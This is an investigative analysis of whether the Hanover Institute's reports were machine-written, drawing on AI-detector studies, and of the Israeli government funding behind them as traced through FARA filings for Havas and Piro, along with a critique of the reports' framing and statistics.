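The most important error here is the false positive, in which a detector mistakes human writing for a machine's. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a critique of the use of detectors in universities, lists detection companies' claims, including 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text for Pangram and a false-positive rate of 0.08% for GPTZero.

Outside researchers have mostly found low false-positive rates too, at least for commercial products and long texts. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. GPTZero's rate in the same tests was 1% or lower on longer texts, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reported that all the commercial detectors did worse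 on passages under 50 words, but the reports at issue here run to 4,500. Detectors' poor reputation comes partly from free tools. BFI's summary of the research, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), gives a false-positive rate of up to 78% for open-source software.

Tests from 2026 gave similar results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 from recent language models, and neither detector made an error. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested detectors on 495 human passages by 99 authors, all from before the release of ChatGPT, as well as on AI text from simple prompts and AI text imitating a particular author. The Decoder reported that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, while a competitor, Originality.ai, wrongly flagged 19. The detectors missed at most 0.7% of the AI text from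 simple prompts but considerably more of the imitations. That weakness could let some machine-written reports pass as human, but it wouldn't explain why GPTZero flagged all 12.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and gave GPTZero a lower overall score than Pangram, 0.909 against 0.982. In the study of American newspapers, the two agreed on 88.2% of 1,000 articles. In 108 of the 118 disagreements, Pangram labelled the article as AI and GPTZero labelled it as human. GPTZero labelled fewer articles as AI in that comparison, which makes its verdict on the Hanover reports somewhat more persuasive.

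The age of the human texts is a better reason for caution. Epoch AI's passages all date from before November 2022, while the Hanover reports date from 2026. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found in November that false-positive rates rise on newer writing. People may have begun to write like chatbots, or some of the supposedly human texts may contain undisclosed AI writing. Either way, the false-positive rate for a think-tank report from 2026 is probably higher than the zero Epoch AI measured, though nothing suggests it is high enough to account for 12 out of 12.

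The single "moderate" verdict gives little reason for doubt. GPTZero labels texts "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" and gives a confidence level for each label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that accepting lower-confidence "AI" labels raised the false-positive rate only marginally. The rate rose tenfold when the researchers also counted "Mixed" as AI, but Responsible Statecraft reported that GPTZero had flagged the twelfth article as AI-written.

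### What 15 tests can support

The two outlets tested at most 15 different reports out of 124, but a small sample can still be informative when all the results agree. If GPTZero would flag a share p of all the reports, the chance that it would flag all of 12 randomly chosen ones is roughly p¹², which is below 5% when p is under 78%. So if the 12 reports really were chosen at random, GPTZero would very likely flag at least three-quarters of the reports that were online in mid-August. The same calculation for 404 Media's three reports gives a minimum of only 37%, and 404 Media didn't explain how it chose them.

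The error rates of the 12 tests can't simply be multiplied, because the Hanover reports all follow the same template and the errors may not be independent. If GPTZero wrongly flags one human text in a hundred, multiplying would put the chance of 12 false alarms in a row at one in a trillion trillion. But if something in the template misleads GPTZero, such as the constant hedging or the habit of answering a question in the first sentence, it could do so every time, and 12 tests would provide little more evidence than one. Pangram, which another company trained by another method, agrees with GPTZero, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

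A newspaper could remove most of the uncertainty about the sample by running all 560,000 words through Pangram. *Frontier models need only one text* gives the standard price as five cents per hundred words, so this would cost about $280.

More testing wouldn't reveal how much people contributed, however. Someone might have written a full draft and asked a language model to polish it, or typed a question and published whatever came back. The difference matters for Hanover because a person would have chosen every claim in a polished draft, while perhaps nobody chose the claims in a generated report. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* argues that rules allowing polishing but banning generation can't currently be enforced. Pangram labels text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a certain threshold, and other researchers define edited text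 differently.

The usual way to find out whether someone wrote with AI is to investigate the author. For Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026), a committee examined the provost's published writing without using Pangram or any other AI tool. It concluded in October that he had used AI to alter his writing meaningfully and had not been forthcoming about it. The committee complained of limited evidence, but it had a known author whose statements it could assess. Nobody can do this with Hanover's reports while their authors are unknown.

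On the available evidence, a language model probably wrote most of the text in most of the reports. Someone must have directed it, but how closely that person supervised the result is unknown.

### 73 reports in two days

The volume of publication suggests machine writing, though it may not prove it. The Guardian counted almost 354,000 words in the 73 reports of 12 and 13 August, or about 36 reports and 177,000 words a day. These reports averaged roughly 4,850 words each, compared with about 4,000 for the remaining 51.

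A writer who finds sources, reads them and produces 1,000 finished words a day is working at a good pace. At that rate, the institute would have needed 177 writers to produce the two days' output from scratch, or 89 if each wrote 2,000 words a day.

But the release dates don't show when anyone wrote the texts. At least eight reports are dated June or early July, including both studies examined above, and the institute could have held back others until August. An earlier start would sharply reduce the number of writers needed. The following table uses Piro's first work order of 30 April, the earliest report date of 25 June and the second work order of 20 July as possible starting points. It counts weekdays and ignores public holidays.

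| Period of writing | Words | Weekdays | Writers at 1,000 words a day | Writers at 2,000 words a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 August | 354,000 | 2 | 177 | 89 |
| 20 July–14 August | 560,000 | 20 | 28 | 14 |
| 25 June–14 August | 560,000 | 37 | 15 | 8 |
| 30 April–14 August | 560,000 | 77 | 7 | 4 |

A team of seven could therefore have written everything by hand if it had started in the spring. The repetition in the reports would have helped, because writers could paste the description of a study from one report into the next. So the volume rules out a small staff writing by hand in August, but it doesn't rule out human writers, and it is weaker evidence of machine writing than the detector results.

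The cost makes a large human team less plausible. If the $100,000 order for "fact-based" content covered all the reports, it came to about $180 per 1,000 words, before any spending on design, data or management. That rate is possible for freelance work but low for specialist research. The filings don't show that the order covered all the reports, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### If software wrote the reports

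The institute says it withholds the researchers' names for their safety. If a language model wrote the text, that explanation would be misleading, because a language model cannot be harassed and readers would naturally assume that the researchers wrote the text.

Even if a model drafted the reports, the safety argument for anonymity would still have some force. Somebody chose to ask whether Israel is starving Gaza, collected the material and approved the answer, and an angry reader might threaten that person just as readily as an author. The institute could therefore have a good reason to keep the name private. But safety wouldn't justify concealing the use of a model, because disclosing it would endanger no one. The institute already makes this kind of disclosure about its coding.

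If a language model wrote the reports, the advice to rely on their sources would also be harder to follow, because models sometimes attribute claims to sources that don't support them. A reader would want to know whether a person had compared each citation with the original. The report on war crimes muddles Amnesty's findings, which suggests that nobody checked its citations carefully. Checking all 124 reports at two hours each would have kept one person busy for about six weeks, and two hours is not long for 4,500 words of statistics and law.

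## Who paid, and who is named in the filings

The institute openly describes itself as government-funded, The Jerusalem Post reported, but the amount and route of the money are much less clear. According to documents, Israel's Foreign Ministry works through LaPam, LaPam through Havas Media Germany, Havas through Piro, and Piro through at least one subcontractor. Each link is supported by a different document, and some of the documents are stronger evidence than others.

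### From the Foreign Ministry to LaPam

LaPam buys publicity for many ministries, so its name on a contract doesn't show which ministry wanted the work. Targeted Communications Global (2026), another American contractor, handles media relations for Israel. Its paperwork used to include the Ministry of Tourism in the client's name, but in June it filed an amendment that left only LaPam and a Havas company.

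The evidence for the Foreign Ministry's role in Piro's work is the order of 20 July. According to The Jerusalem Post, Havas used that order to hire Piro for a public information initiative on the ministry's behalf, covering Israel and other subjects that the client and the ministry would identify. Piro had mentioned only LaPam and the State of Israel in its June paperwork.

One official's name is also a link to the ministry. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026) is the form on which a registrant describes its foreign client. On it, Piro named two people it deals with at LaPam, Eran Shayovitch and Guy Getz, but left out their titles, which the form asks for.

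*The Eighth Front*, a study of Israel's publicity spending by the Quincy Institute, the think tank that publishes Responsible Statecraft, identifies Shayovitch as chief of staff at the Foreign Ministry. It says he led Project 545, a publicity programme that began in late 2024 with 545 million shekels, then about $150 million. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026), relying on Ynet, instead describes him as an outside adviser brought in by the foreign minister. It says he and the ministry's director general took over the publicity budget.

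The two accounts disagree about Getz's job, but both connect him with the Foreign Ministry and neither places him at LaPam. Piro was already dealing with him by 2 June, so the ministry was probably involved before the July order.

### From LaPam to Havas

The link between LaPam and Havas is the least documented, because nobody has published a contract between them that covers Piro's work. The Guardian searched Israeli procurement records and found that LaPam had given Havas companies three contracts in 2019, worth about $85.5 million in total, and another in March 2023, worth $58.3 million. LaPam awarded all four without a competitive tender. The 2023 contract expired on 15 March 2024, and the newspaper found no later award in records up to 5 August 2026. LaPam may have extended the old contract or signed a new one without publishing it.

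So the link depends largely on Piro's own statement. On the Justice Department's form, Piro named its client as Havas Media Germany "on behalf of" LaPam and ticked the box for a foreign government. Rosenberg signed it under penalty of perjury. A New York company has little to gain by falsely telling the US government that it works for Israel, so the form is good evidence even without the contract.

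The same chain of names appears at the foot of the reports, including the Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Which Antisemitic Narratives Are Gaining Search Attention?* (2026). According to Politis, Rosenberg also told Politico that Israel had hired Piro.

Havas's own disclosures used to provide part of this missing information, because its American subsidiary was itself a registered agent of the Israeli government and had to itemise its income. The Guardian found in one of these disclosures that the subsidiary had received $2,951,745 from its German sister company for the Israeli account in the six months to 31 October 2023.

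The subsidiary ended its registration on 31 October 2025, a week after Havas first paid Clock Tower X, Brad Parscale's company. The German company now pays American contractors directly and, as a foreign principal, does not have to file anything. The change may not have been complete, because Targeted Communications Global still named Havas's American company as its intermediary in June 2026.

### From Havas to Piro

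The link between Havas and Piro is the best documented. Piro's June exhibits include a work order on Havas Media Germany's letterhead, addressed to Piro and dated 30 April 2026, with a list of services and prices.

The order describes a "pilot digital communications program" for audiences in the United States and doesn't mention Israel or LaPam. Its only hint of a foreign government is a closing note that the services will be disclosed under FARA. A reader would need Piro's accompanying forms to tell who the client was.

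Piro, unlike the institute, is easy to find in public records. NYS Department of State's *Entity Information* (2016), a printout that Piro attached to its registration, dates the company's first state filing to 19 July 2010 and names Rosenberg as chief executive. The printout was almost ten years old when Piro submitted it. In its *Registration Statement* (2026), Piro reports that Rosenberg and Timothy Piper now each own half the shares and serve as co-presidents, with no outside investors or board members.

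### Did Havas create the content?

Havas is the client in these filings, and Piro is the company that registered. In the July order, as The Jerusalem Post describes it, Havas engaged Piro for research, editorial development, creative work and production, which are the tasks involved in creating content. The filings don't support Gizmodo's claim that "French PR firm Havas Media" created the institute's content, and Gizmodo was wrong that Havas is required to file paperwork under FARA.

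The mistake may have started with Politico's original story, which Malouf's *Why is Havas Working On Unethical PR for the Israeli Government?* quotes at length. Politico wrote that Havas "appears to have stood up" an institute "via one of its subcontractors", Piro. Without "appears" and the mention of a subcontractor, that sentence is close to Gizmodo's. Novara Media distinguished the two companies' roles, writing that Piro created the institute as part of its work for Havas.

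In its registration statement, Piro named Havas Media Germany as another organisation that would participate in the "preparation or dissemination" of informational materials. This could mean that Havas would help write the material or only that it would help place it online. Piro also gave this answer in June, seven weeks before the July order. Someone at Havas may have contributed text, but Piro is the company with a contract to produce it.

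### The $900,000 order

Havas called the April order the "Digital Storytelling Pilot". It has six priced items:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Strategy and content development, including audience research, messaging and scriptwriting | $190,000 |
| Production oversight and creative direction | $80,000 |
| Video production costs, including crews, on-camera talent, locations, equipment and editing | $400,000 |
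| Distribution advice and programme evaluation | $95,000 |
| Media strategy and consultation | $35,000 |
| Measurement and analytics | $100,000 |
| **Total** | **$900,000** |

This looks like the budget for a video campaign. Video production and its oversight account for $480,000, or 53% of the total, and the writing mentioned in the order is scriptwriting. The work also suits Rosenberg, who produced Spike Lee's *Inside Man*, as Responsible Statecraft noted. None of the six items is for a website, a written report or an institute.

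But when Piro registered, it already listed websites and short-form video platforms among the ways it would distribute material, with the web addresses given as "to be determined". Some of the $190,000 for strategy and content could therefore have gone towards Hanover. Audience research done for the videos could also have helped someone choose the institute's questions.

It is equally possible that none of the $900,000 reached the institute. The Jerusalem Post pointed out that the filings don't show which websites or videos the pilot produced. Assigning the whole sum to Hanover would mean assuming that the $400,000 budgeted for film crews, actors and editing went to a website of text and charts.

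### The $100,000 order

The July order, which Havas called the "Fact-Based Content Initiative", fits the institute much better. It covers "accurate, substantiated, and accessible content" for $100,000, in two monthly instalments of $50,000.

In the passage Malouf quotes, Politico reported that Piro had disclosed over a dozen Hanover articles as part of a $100,000 campaign. Politico and 404 Media both quote the campaign's stated purpose, to "educate the U.S. public regarding Israel and related issues". That wording doesn't appear in Piro's June registration forms, so it presumably comes from the July paperwork, which strengthens the connection between Piro and Hanover.

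The disclosure at the foot of the filed reports doesn't identify an order or give a price. The July order very probably covered the institute, but the filings therefore don't rule out that it covered other things too.

The Jerusalem Post dates the order for the extra $100,000 to 20 July, while 404 Media wrote that an invoice showing it was "filed on June 20". The July date is almost certainly right, and 404 Media probably misread the month. The July date fits both the amendment of 29 July, in which Piro told the department about an "Additional work order", and the registration of Hai Tran, a subcontractor, on 22 July. It also explains why Responsible Statecraft's July article mentioned only the $900,000 contract.

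### Reports older than the order

Some of the reports are dated June, weeks before the July order. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's report on search trends, dated 26 June, tracks American Google searches for 18 terms that the institute associates with antisemitism. According to its source notes, the institute retrieved the figures in June, so somebody was apparently working on the report about three weeks before Havas ordered any "fact-based" content.

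After Politico's story appeared, the institute added a page about its funding that gave a partial explanation. According to the page, which The Guardian quoted, an earlier version had stated that the institute "operated without external funding", and "that was true when it was written".

If so, the institute may have begun as somebody's own project, which Piro later brought under the Israeli contract. That would fit the June dates and the phrase "original founder" on the "about" page. Alternatively, Piro could have prepared the website at its own expense, hoping to win an order for it.

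Piro had been a registered agent for LaPam since 2 June, more than three weeks before the earliest date on any known report. If Piro was already running the website then, "without external funding" could be read less generously, as meaning only that no money had arrived yet. The statement is hard to assess without knowing when the institute wrote the earlier version and who was paying for the website at the time.

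### Why news outlets gave different prices

The reported cost of the project ranges from $100,000 to $1 million, because outlets counted different orders:

- Politico gave $100,000, the value of the July order, and Politis and Novara Media repeated it.
- Responsible Statecraft gave $900,000, the value of the April order.
- The Jerusalem Post and The Guardian added the two together and gave $1 million as the total value of Piro's contracts.

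All three figures are accurate contract values, but $900,000 and $1 million overstate the institute's price because they include the video budget. The figures are easy to confuse. Malouf's article quotes Politico's $100,000 and then, a few paragraphs later, cites Responsible Statecraft in stating that Piro received $900,000 for the work.

The best estimate for the institute is therefore up to $100,000, plus an unknown and possibly zero share of the April order.

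### Whether Piro has received the money

The two work orders do not show that anyone was paid. A work order sets out what a contractor will do and for how much, and the client may later cancel it, shorten it or pay late. But Responsible Statecraft wrote that Piro "has received $900,000 from the Israeli government", and 404 Media called the two orders invoices and wrote that Havas "paid" the $100,000.

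The filings contain some evidence against payment. When Piro registered on 2 June, it reported that it had neither received nor spent any money on the Israeli account. Every item in the April order has "TBD" in place of a date, and a note makes all dates subject to "client approval".

Piro also left the budget for informational materials blank on its registration statement, although it filed the $900,000 order the same evening. It may not have considered the order a firm budget, or it may have filled in the form carelessly.

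Payments can fall well short of the amount agreed in a contract. According to the Quincy Institute, SKDK, an American public affairs firm close to the Democratic Party, signed a $600,000 contract with Israel in April 2025. SKDK announced that it was ending the work a day after an investigative outlet revealed that the job included a programme of automated social media accounts. SKDK's filings show that it received only $150,000.

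Piro may well have received more since June. The July order provided for monthly instalments, and the website it seems to have paid for did appear. The firm's first six-monthly report to the Justice Department should show whether there were further payments. That report covers the period up to about the beginning of December 2026, and FARA allows another 30 days to file it.

### Havas's other American contractors

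Piro's contracts are small beside Havas's payments to other American firms. According to The Guardian, Justice Department filings record $15 million from Havas to Clock Tower X, Parscale's firm, between October 2025 and March 2026, and almost $9.9 million to Targeted Communications Global in the last three months of 2025. In April, Axios gave a lower figure for Clock Tower X, $9 million. The Quincy Institute counted seven American firms under Havas since 2024. It also reported a $900,000 effort by Bridges Partners to pay social media influencers and $161,500 for the influencer Yoav Davis, and put the Clock Tower X contract at $46.5 million over a year. The $46.5 million probably includes money that Havas had scheduled but not yet paid. EconoTimes' *DOJ Lists Foreign-Agent Forms for Workers Drop Site Links to Rogers* described a Clock Tower X order for $4.5 million of advertising a month from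 April to October 2026. That comes to $31.5 million, which added to the $15 million already paid makes exactly $46.5 million. Piro's two orders are about 2% of that total, and the July order alone is about 0.2%.

### The people in the filings

Seven people are named in connection with Piro's work for LaPam. Five registered or did work on Piro's side, and the other two are the officials Piro listed as its contacts.

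| Name | Stated role | Stated pay or interest |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Rosenberg | Co-founder and co-president of Piro; strategic communications and media relations | Owns 50% of Piro |
| Timothy Piper | Co-founder and co-president of Piro; strategic communications and media relations | Owns 50% of Piro; salary not based solely on this client |
| Carlos Cruz | Strategic communications and media relations for Piro | None given |
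| Hai Tran | Subcontractor to Piro, "Digital Strategist" | Flat fee of $50,000 |
| Ashira Solomon | Filed an individual form on 19 August; role unclear | Unclear |
| Eran Shayovitch | Israeli official with whom Piro deals | None given |
| Guy Getz | Israeli official with whom Piro deals | None given |

The stated roles are too vague to show who did what. Rosenberg, Piper and Cruz all have the same description, "strategic communications and media relations services", which could cover anything from writing a report to calling a journalist. Piper's individual form, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Short Form Registration Statement* (2026), adds only that he works on the account part time.

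Tran is the easiest to connect with the institute. He founded Res, a company whose software helps businesses get cited by chatbots. The filings don't show that he worked on Hanover, as The Jerusalem Post said, but other evidence makes it likely. On 13 August, The Guardian archived a file from the institute's website that was Res's standard text and didn't mention Hanover. Politico, in the passage Malouf quotes, also found technical signs that the website was built or hosted with Res. Asked about this, Tran told Politico that he had disclosed his role in his filing.

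Piro may have paid Tran out of the July order. His fee equals one of that order's two instalments, and he registered two days after the order's date. If the fee did come from that order, only half of the $100,000 was left for everything else, which would make a large team of human writers even less likely. But Piro could also have paid him from the April order or from its own funds.

Less is known about Solomon. The U.S. Department of Justice's list of Piro's filings gives her name and the date of her form, but no job title or fee. She filed five days after Politico's story, when the burst of publishing was over. She may have joined the account only then, or she may have worked on it earlier and filed late.

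There could be other names in the filings. The file name of Solomon's form ends in 7, and the department seems to number each type of document in order, as it does with the copies of the reports, which suggests that Solomon's was the seventh individual form. Rosenberg, Piper, Cruz, Tran and Solomon would account for five. The other two may belong to people no reporter has mentioned, or they may be corrected versions of earlier forms.

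No filing is known to identify anyone as a Hanover researcher or as the institute's founder. The Jerusalem Post found neither when it looked in mid-August. Solomon registered after that, so a researcher's name could still appear on her form. Rosenberg and Piper founded Piro, but nothing in the filings connects either of them with the institute's unnamed "original founder".

The filings list no one as a researcher, which is somewhat surprising. The instructions on the Justice Department's individual form require one from each employee or agent who does more than clerical work for the foreign client. If people at Piro researched and wrote 560,000 words for LaPam, their names should be on such forms. The writers may be among the five people listed, under the heading "strategic communications", or Piro may have obtained the text from another company or not registered everyone it should have.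 The short list would also make sense if a language model did most of the writing.

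## Whether the funder shaped the reports

A government can pay for research without deciding what it concludes. The US government funds the Congressional Budget Office, which regularly tells politicians that their bills will cost more than they claim. A government can also direct research by choosing the questions, reading the drafts or rejecting conclusions it dislikes. Or the researchers may already agree with the government and need no direction. Outsiders will find it hard to tell these last two cases apart, because a report that favours Israel could come from somebody following instructions or from somebody who already held that opinion.

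US law distinguishes between funding an organisation and directing it. The US Department of Justice form on which Piro described its client has separate boxes for whether a foreign government supervises, owns, directs, controls, finances or subsidises the client. Piro did not need to fill them in because it listed the client as a government.

Piro's registration is some evidence of direction. FARA covers people who act at a foreign principal's order or request, or under its direction or control, so Piro has in effect accepted that it works at least at Israel's request. In 1982 a federal appeals court described such a request as falling "somewhere between a command and a plea". Acting on one goes further than accepting a grant, but it doesn't show that anybody in Israel edited a report. Some firms also register out of caution, because wilful failure to register is a crime.

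### The institute's position

The institute says it is government-funded and, because of its funding and registration, declines to call itself "independent, nonpartisan or neutral", as The Jerusalem Post reported. It asks readers to judge its sourcing and methods instead, and says it presents competing findings where the evidence is contested. A website that wanted to hide its sponsor completely would probably be less candid.

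According to AIthropology Lab, the institute also makes the stronger claim that the funder does not choose topics, examine drafts or approve conclusions before publication. The lab's essay paraphrases this claim in Hebrew, so the institute's English wording could be somewhat broader or narrower.

Whether the institute's claim is believable depends on whom it means by the funder. If it means LaPam, the claim is easy to believe, because an advertising agency has no obvious reason to read drafts about Gaza, but the Foreign Ministry and Havas could still have been involved. Piro receives the money, so it isn't a funder, and it could have chosen every topic and approved every conclusion without making the claim false.

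This gap is serious because the researchers may be Piro's own staff and subcontractors. If they are, the claim that the funder keeps its distance means only that a client did not interfere with its publicity firm's work. Readers will probably take it to mean that researchers worked undisturbed.

The claim also doesn't account for a client's ability to influence the work by picking a sympathetic contractor before a report is written or declining to renew the contract afterward. Piro would have known this even without instructions.

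### The two work orders

The April order seems to conflict with the claim about drafts and conclusions. Its first item includes "content review and approval process management", so Piro was charging to organise the review and approval of content. The order doesn't name the person who approves. In advertising, the client normally approves a script before paying for a film crew, so the most likely candidates are Havas or an Israeli official. A separate item covers Piro's "quality control and compliance review", so the approval in the first item was probably more than an internal check.

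The April order is mainly for video. It shows that the client and the contractor planned an approval process for scripts and clips, but not that they used the same process for written reports in August. The order's only explicit mention of "client approval" concerns dates.

The volume of text makes it doubtful that anyone in Israel read every draft. On 12 and 13 August the institute released about 177,000 words a day, which would take one person nearly 12 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Officials could have read the drafts over the preceding weeks, but approving a list of titles would have taken only a few minutes. A busy client could therefore influence the topics much more easily than the text.

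The July order lets the client and the Foreign Ministry identify subjects. On its face, this contradicts the claim that the funder does not choose topics.

Both could still be true if "subjects" are broader than "topics". The ministry might, for example, have asked for a report on humanitarian aid and left Piro to choose the question "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?" In a LinkedIn post quoted by 404 Media, Rosenberg described a Piro service that looks for places where a brand's narrative is "thin, inconsistent, or missing" and strengthens it there. A firm doing this for Israel could choose starvation, genocide and apartheid as topics without being told to.

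The ministry may also have had a right to identify subjects and never used it, or the institute's claim may be untrue. The contract alone isn't enough to settle this.

Everything-PR's *Israel's FARA Firms* (2026), an article on a public relations trade site, describes another contract from the same summer, under which Sniper Advertising Services, a Florida firm, runs advertisements for Israel's foreign and tourism ministries. The one-year agreement took effect on 18 June and gives the ministries the right to review the creative work and select the audiences. Almost any advertiser would want that right, so the comparison doesn't prove much about research reports, but it suggests that the Foreign Ministry would not usually give a contractor complete freedom.

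The emails between Piro and its client would be much better evidence than the contracts. FARA requires registrants to keep such correspondence and lets Justice Department officials inspect it, but the public can't see it.

### The statement about external funding

The institute maintains that its earlier claim to have no external funding "was true when it was written". Nobody has published the date it was written, but the claim can be checked against the filings for each period when the institute could have written it.

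| When the institute wrote it | Situation at the time | Whether it was true |
|---|---|---|
| Before 30 April | No known agreement between Havas and Piro | Probably |
| 30 April to 2 June | Piro had the $900,000 order but reported receiving no money | Literally true, but misleading if Piro was behind the institute |
| 2 June to 20 July | Piro was a registered agent; the first reports are dated 25 and 26 June | Only if none of the April money went to the institute |
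| 20 July to 6 August | Piro also had the order for "fact-based" content | Only if no money for it had arrived |
| After 6 August | Piro was filing the reports as LaPam's material | Almost certainly not |

In the third period, the statement could be true if the institute was still somebody's private project. Two details in the filings fit with that. On 2 June, Piro told the Justice Department that it had not yet done any registrable work for this client. The department's list of copies of distributed material also starts at number 1 on 7 August, so Piro filed none in June or July. If the website was online in June as a private project, Piro had no reason to file its reports. But Piro would also have had nothing to file if the website didn't exist yet.

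If the institute began as a private project, its statement that it had no external funding would have been honest, at least at first. Leaving it online after the Israeli funding was agreed would have been dishonest. If the statement was still there on 6 August, visitors could have read it on the same website whose footer named an Israeli government agency.

The June dates also can't prove that the reports were free of the funder's influence. The institute updated several of the reports on 6 August without saying what it had changed. It may have added only the legal notice or rewritten whole sections after the July order. Anyone who saved a copy in June or July could compare it with the August version.

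The subjects of the reports seem to have changed over the summer. The reports known to date from June and early July deal with antisemitism, chatbots and media coverage, which suits an institute that says it "studies the inputs fueling antisemitism in the United States". The reports on civilian harm in Gaza and on Israeli war crimes are dated 6 and 10 August. These fit an order for content about Israel better than they fit that mission.

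This is weak evidence that the order influenced the choice of subjects. It rests on about a dozen of the 124 reports, and two of the early reports already examined coverage of the Gaza war. An institute could also broaden its interests without outside influence.

### The missing verdict

According to Wullman, the Guardian found that the reports consistently frame evidence in ways that soften criticism of Israel. In 20 of the 124 reports, the institute responds to accusations such as genocide or apartheid by noting that no court has issued a final verdict.

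This is mostly fair as a statement of law, but incomplete on apartheid. South Africa's genocide case against Israel was still before the International Court of Justice when the reports appeared. In a 2024 advisory opinion, the court found that Israel had breached a treaty article that condemns "racial segregation and apartheid", without specifying which of the two it meant. An advisory opinion is not a verdict in a case between two states, so a writer could correctly say that there is no verdict while omitting the court's most relevant statement.

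The report on starvation in Gaza argues from the missing verdict to a more general claim, that agreement among organisations can't replace a court ruling. That is true, but a court ruling isn't the only reason to believe something. Agreement among the six documents it counts makes the conclusion more likely if they rest on separately gathered evidence, but adds little if they all repeat the same few sources. It would be useful to find out which is the case, but the passage 404 Media quoted treats the question as irrelevant.

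The institute dismisses each organisation as a body "assembling material, applying its own threshold, and publishing", a description that also fits the institute's own studies.

When the subject is antisemitism, the institute relies on surveys and on researchers who sort online comments into categories, without asking for a court ruling. The difference is partly reasonable, because genocide is a crime with a legal definition and antisemitism is mostly a matter for social science. But it means the institute requires a court ruling before it accepts an accusation against Israel, while it accepts a claim about Israel's critics on the basis of a published paper.

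### Recurring labels and citations

The institute attaches the phrase "a party to the events" to both sides' figures. This is better evidence of fairness, because a crude propagandist would have applied it only to the other side's.

Even so, the same warning can affect the two sides unequally. Most counts of deaths in Gaza come from the territory's Health Ministry, so on that subject the warning mainly affects Palestinian figures. On aid deliveries, it would more often affect Israeli ones. The Guardian's total of 55 reports doesn't show how often each side's figures get the warning, and a separate count for each would be more informative.

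The institute's favourite source is harder to defend. The institute cites this 2022 study 454 times across 88 reports. The study examined 4,500 comments reacting to the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, with 1,500 each from the Facebook pages of British, French and German news outlets. The researchers classed 26.9% of the British comments as antisemitic, compared with 13.6% of the German and 12.6% of the French. The study contains no American comments, although the institute is supposed to study American antisemitism.

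Some of the figures the institute takes from the study are very small. *Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the antisemitic British comments, or about 21 Facebook comments, compared Israel to apartheid South Africa or otherwise used the apartheid analogy. The institute warns that the study covers reactions to one event and that using the analogy is not in itself antisemitic.

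The study appears in 71% of the reports, which is strange given its careful warnings. Responsible Statecraft noticed that many of the reports end by connecting their topic to rising antisemitism, often with the same citations. A reader who wanted to know whether Israel was starving Gaza is thus left thinking about how accusations against Israel affect Jews, which is a legitimate concern but is irrelevant to whether the accusation is true.

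The habit fits the Israeli government's position, but that doesn't prove the government asked for it. An institute devoted to antisemitism might want every report to end on that subject, and a language model given a standing instruction and a short list of approved studies would produce this kind of repetition. Somebody probably gave such an instruction, but it could have been anyone from the "original founder" to the Foreign Ministry.

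### Is anti-Zionism antisemitism?

Gizmodo wrote that the reports try to suggest that anti-Zionism is the same as antisemitism. The institute's main report on the subject explicitly rejects this, describing the two as related but different. It notes that researchers have not settled the question and warns that its figures depend on a contested definition of antisemitism that counts some statements about Israel as antisemitic.

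Gizmodo's reading makes more sense if one looks only at the top of the page, where the subheading says a model "explains over 55% of anti-Israel attitudes". Many people would take this to mean that antisemitism causes more than half of all hostility to Israel.

The study behind it found something else. The researchers measured how strongly people in three American samples held anti-Israel attitudes, and their model accounted for more than 55% of the variance, which is a measure of how much people's scores differ from one another:

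R² = 1 − (variation the model fails to predict) / (total variation)

A high R² means that the model predicts people's scores well, not that 55% of the attitudes, or of the people who hold them, are antisemitic. The predictors also include belief in conspiracies involving Israel and Zionists. People who believe that Israel is secretly plotting will tend to dislike it, so a strong prediction isn't very surprising.

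The body of the report correctly refers to "variance". The subheading is wrong because it omits the word, and it is the line that a hurried reader or a chatbot is most likely to pick up. The mistake favours the Israeli position, but it is very common in popular writing about statistics, so it could be an accident.

### The report that contradicts Netanyahu

Responsible Statecraft pointed to a report that goes against the Israeli government's account of American universities. Netanyahu told the news site Breitbart in 2025 that Europeans and Qataris had spent billions at these universities to vilify Israel and Jews. The Hanover Institute studied 20 campuses and called the foreign-funding explanation "weak and full of exceptions" and the money "a talking point the records do not carry". Cornell, for instance, disclosed the most foreign money of the 20, $4.2 billion, but had a middling rate of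 antisemitic incidents.

A ministry that approved every conclusion would probably have objected to that phrase. Piro still filed the report under LaPam's name on 7 August, so either nobody in the Israeli government read it closely or nobody minded. This modestly supports the institute's claim that the funder does not approve conclusions.

The report is dated 26 June, more than three weeks before the July order gave the client and the ministry a say over subjects. The institute may have reached the conclusion while nobody was paying for its work, so the report is weaker support than a later one would be.

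The report isn't bad for Israel, either. Instead of foreign money, it emphasizes the number of arrests at the pro-Palestinian protests of spring 2024, which has a correlation of 0.81 with the number of antisemitic incidents, compared with 0.40 for foreign funding. The institute repeatedly denies that the protests caused the incidents, but it ends the report by complaining that the public talks too much about the money and too little about the arrests. Netanyahu had called the protesters "antisemitic mobs" in April 2024.

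The evidence is too weak to support either conclusion. If the 20 campuses were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.72 for the funding correlation and from about 0.57 to 0.92 for the arrest correlation. These ranges overlap, so foreign money could matter nearly as much as the arrests. But the sample wasn't random, because the institute deliberately included many campuses with large protests or many Jewish students. The institute also cites a study of 349 institutions that found more antisemitic incidents at universities with foreign funding, though its authors called the result preliminary.

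The link with arrests may also partly reflect how incidents were counted. The incident counts come from the AMCHA Initiative, an advocacy group that counts some anti-Israel expression as antisemitic. A campus with bigger protests would have more slogans for AMCHA to record. The institute labels AMCHA an advocacy group and warns that famous campuses get more scrutiny, but it presents arrests and incidents as "two separately measured things".

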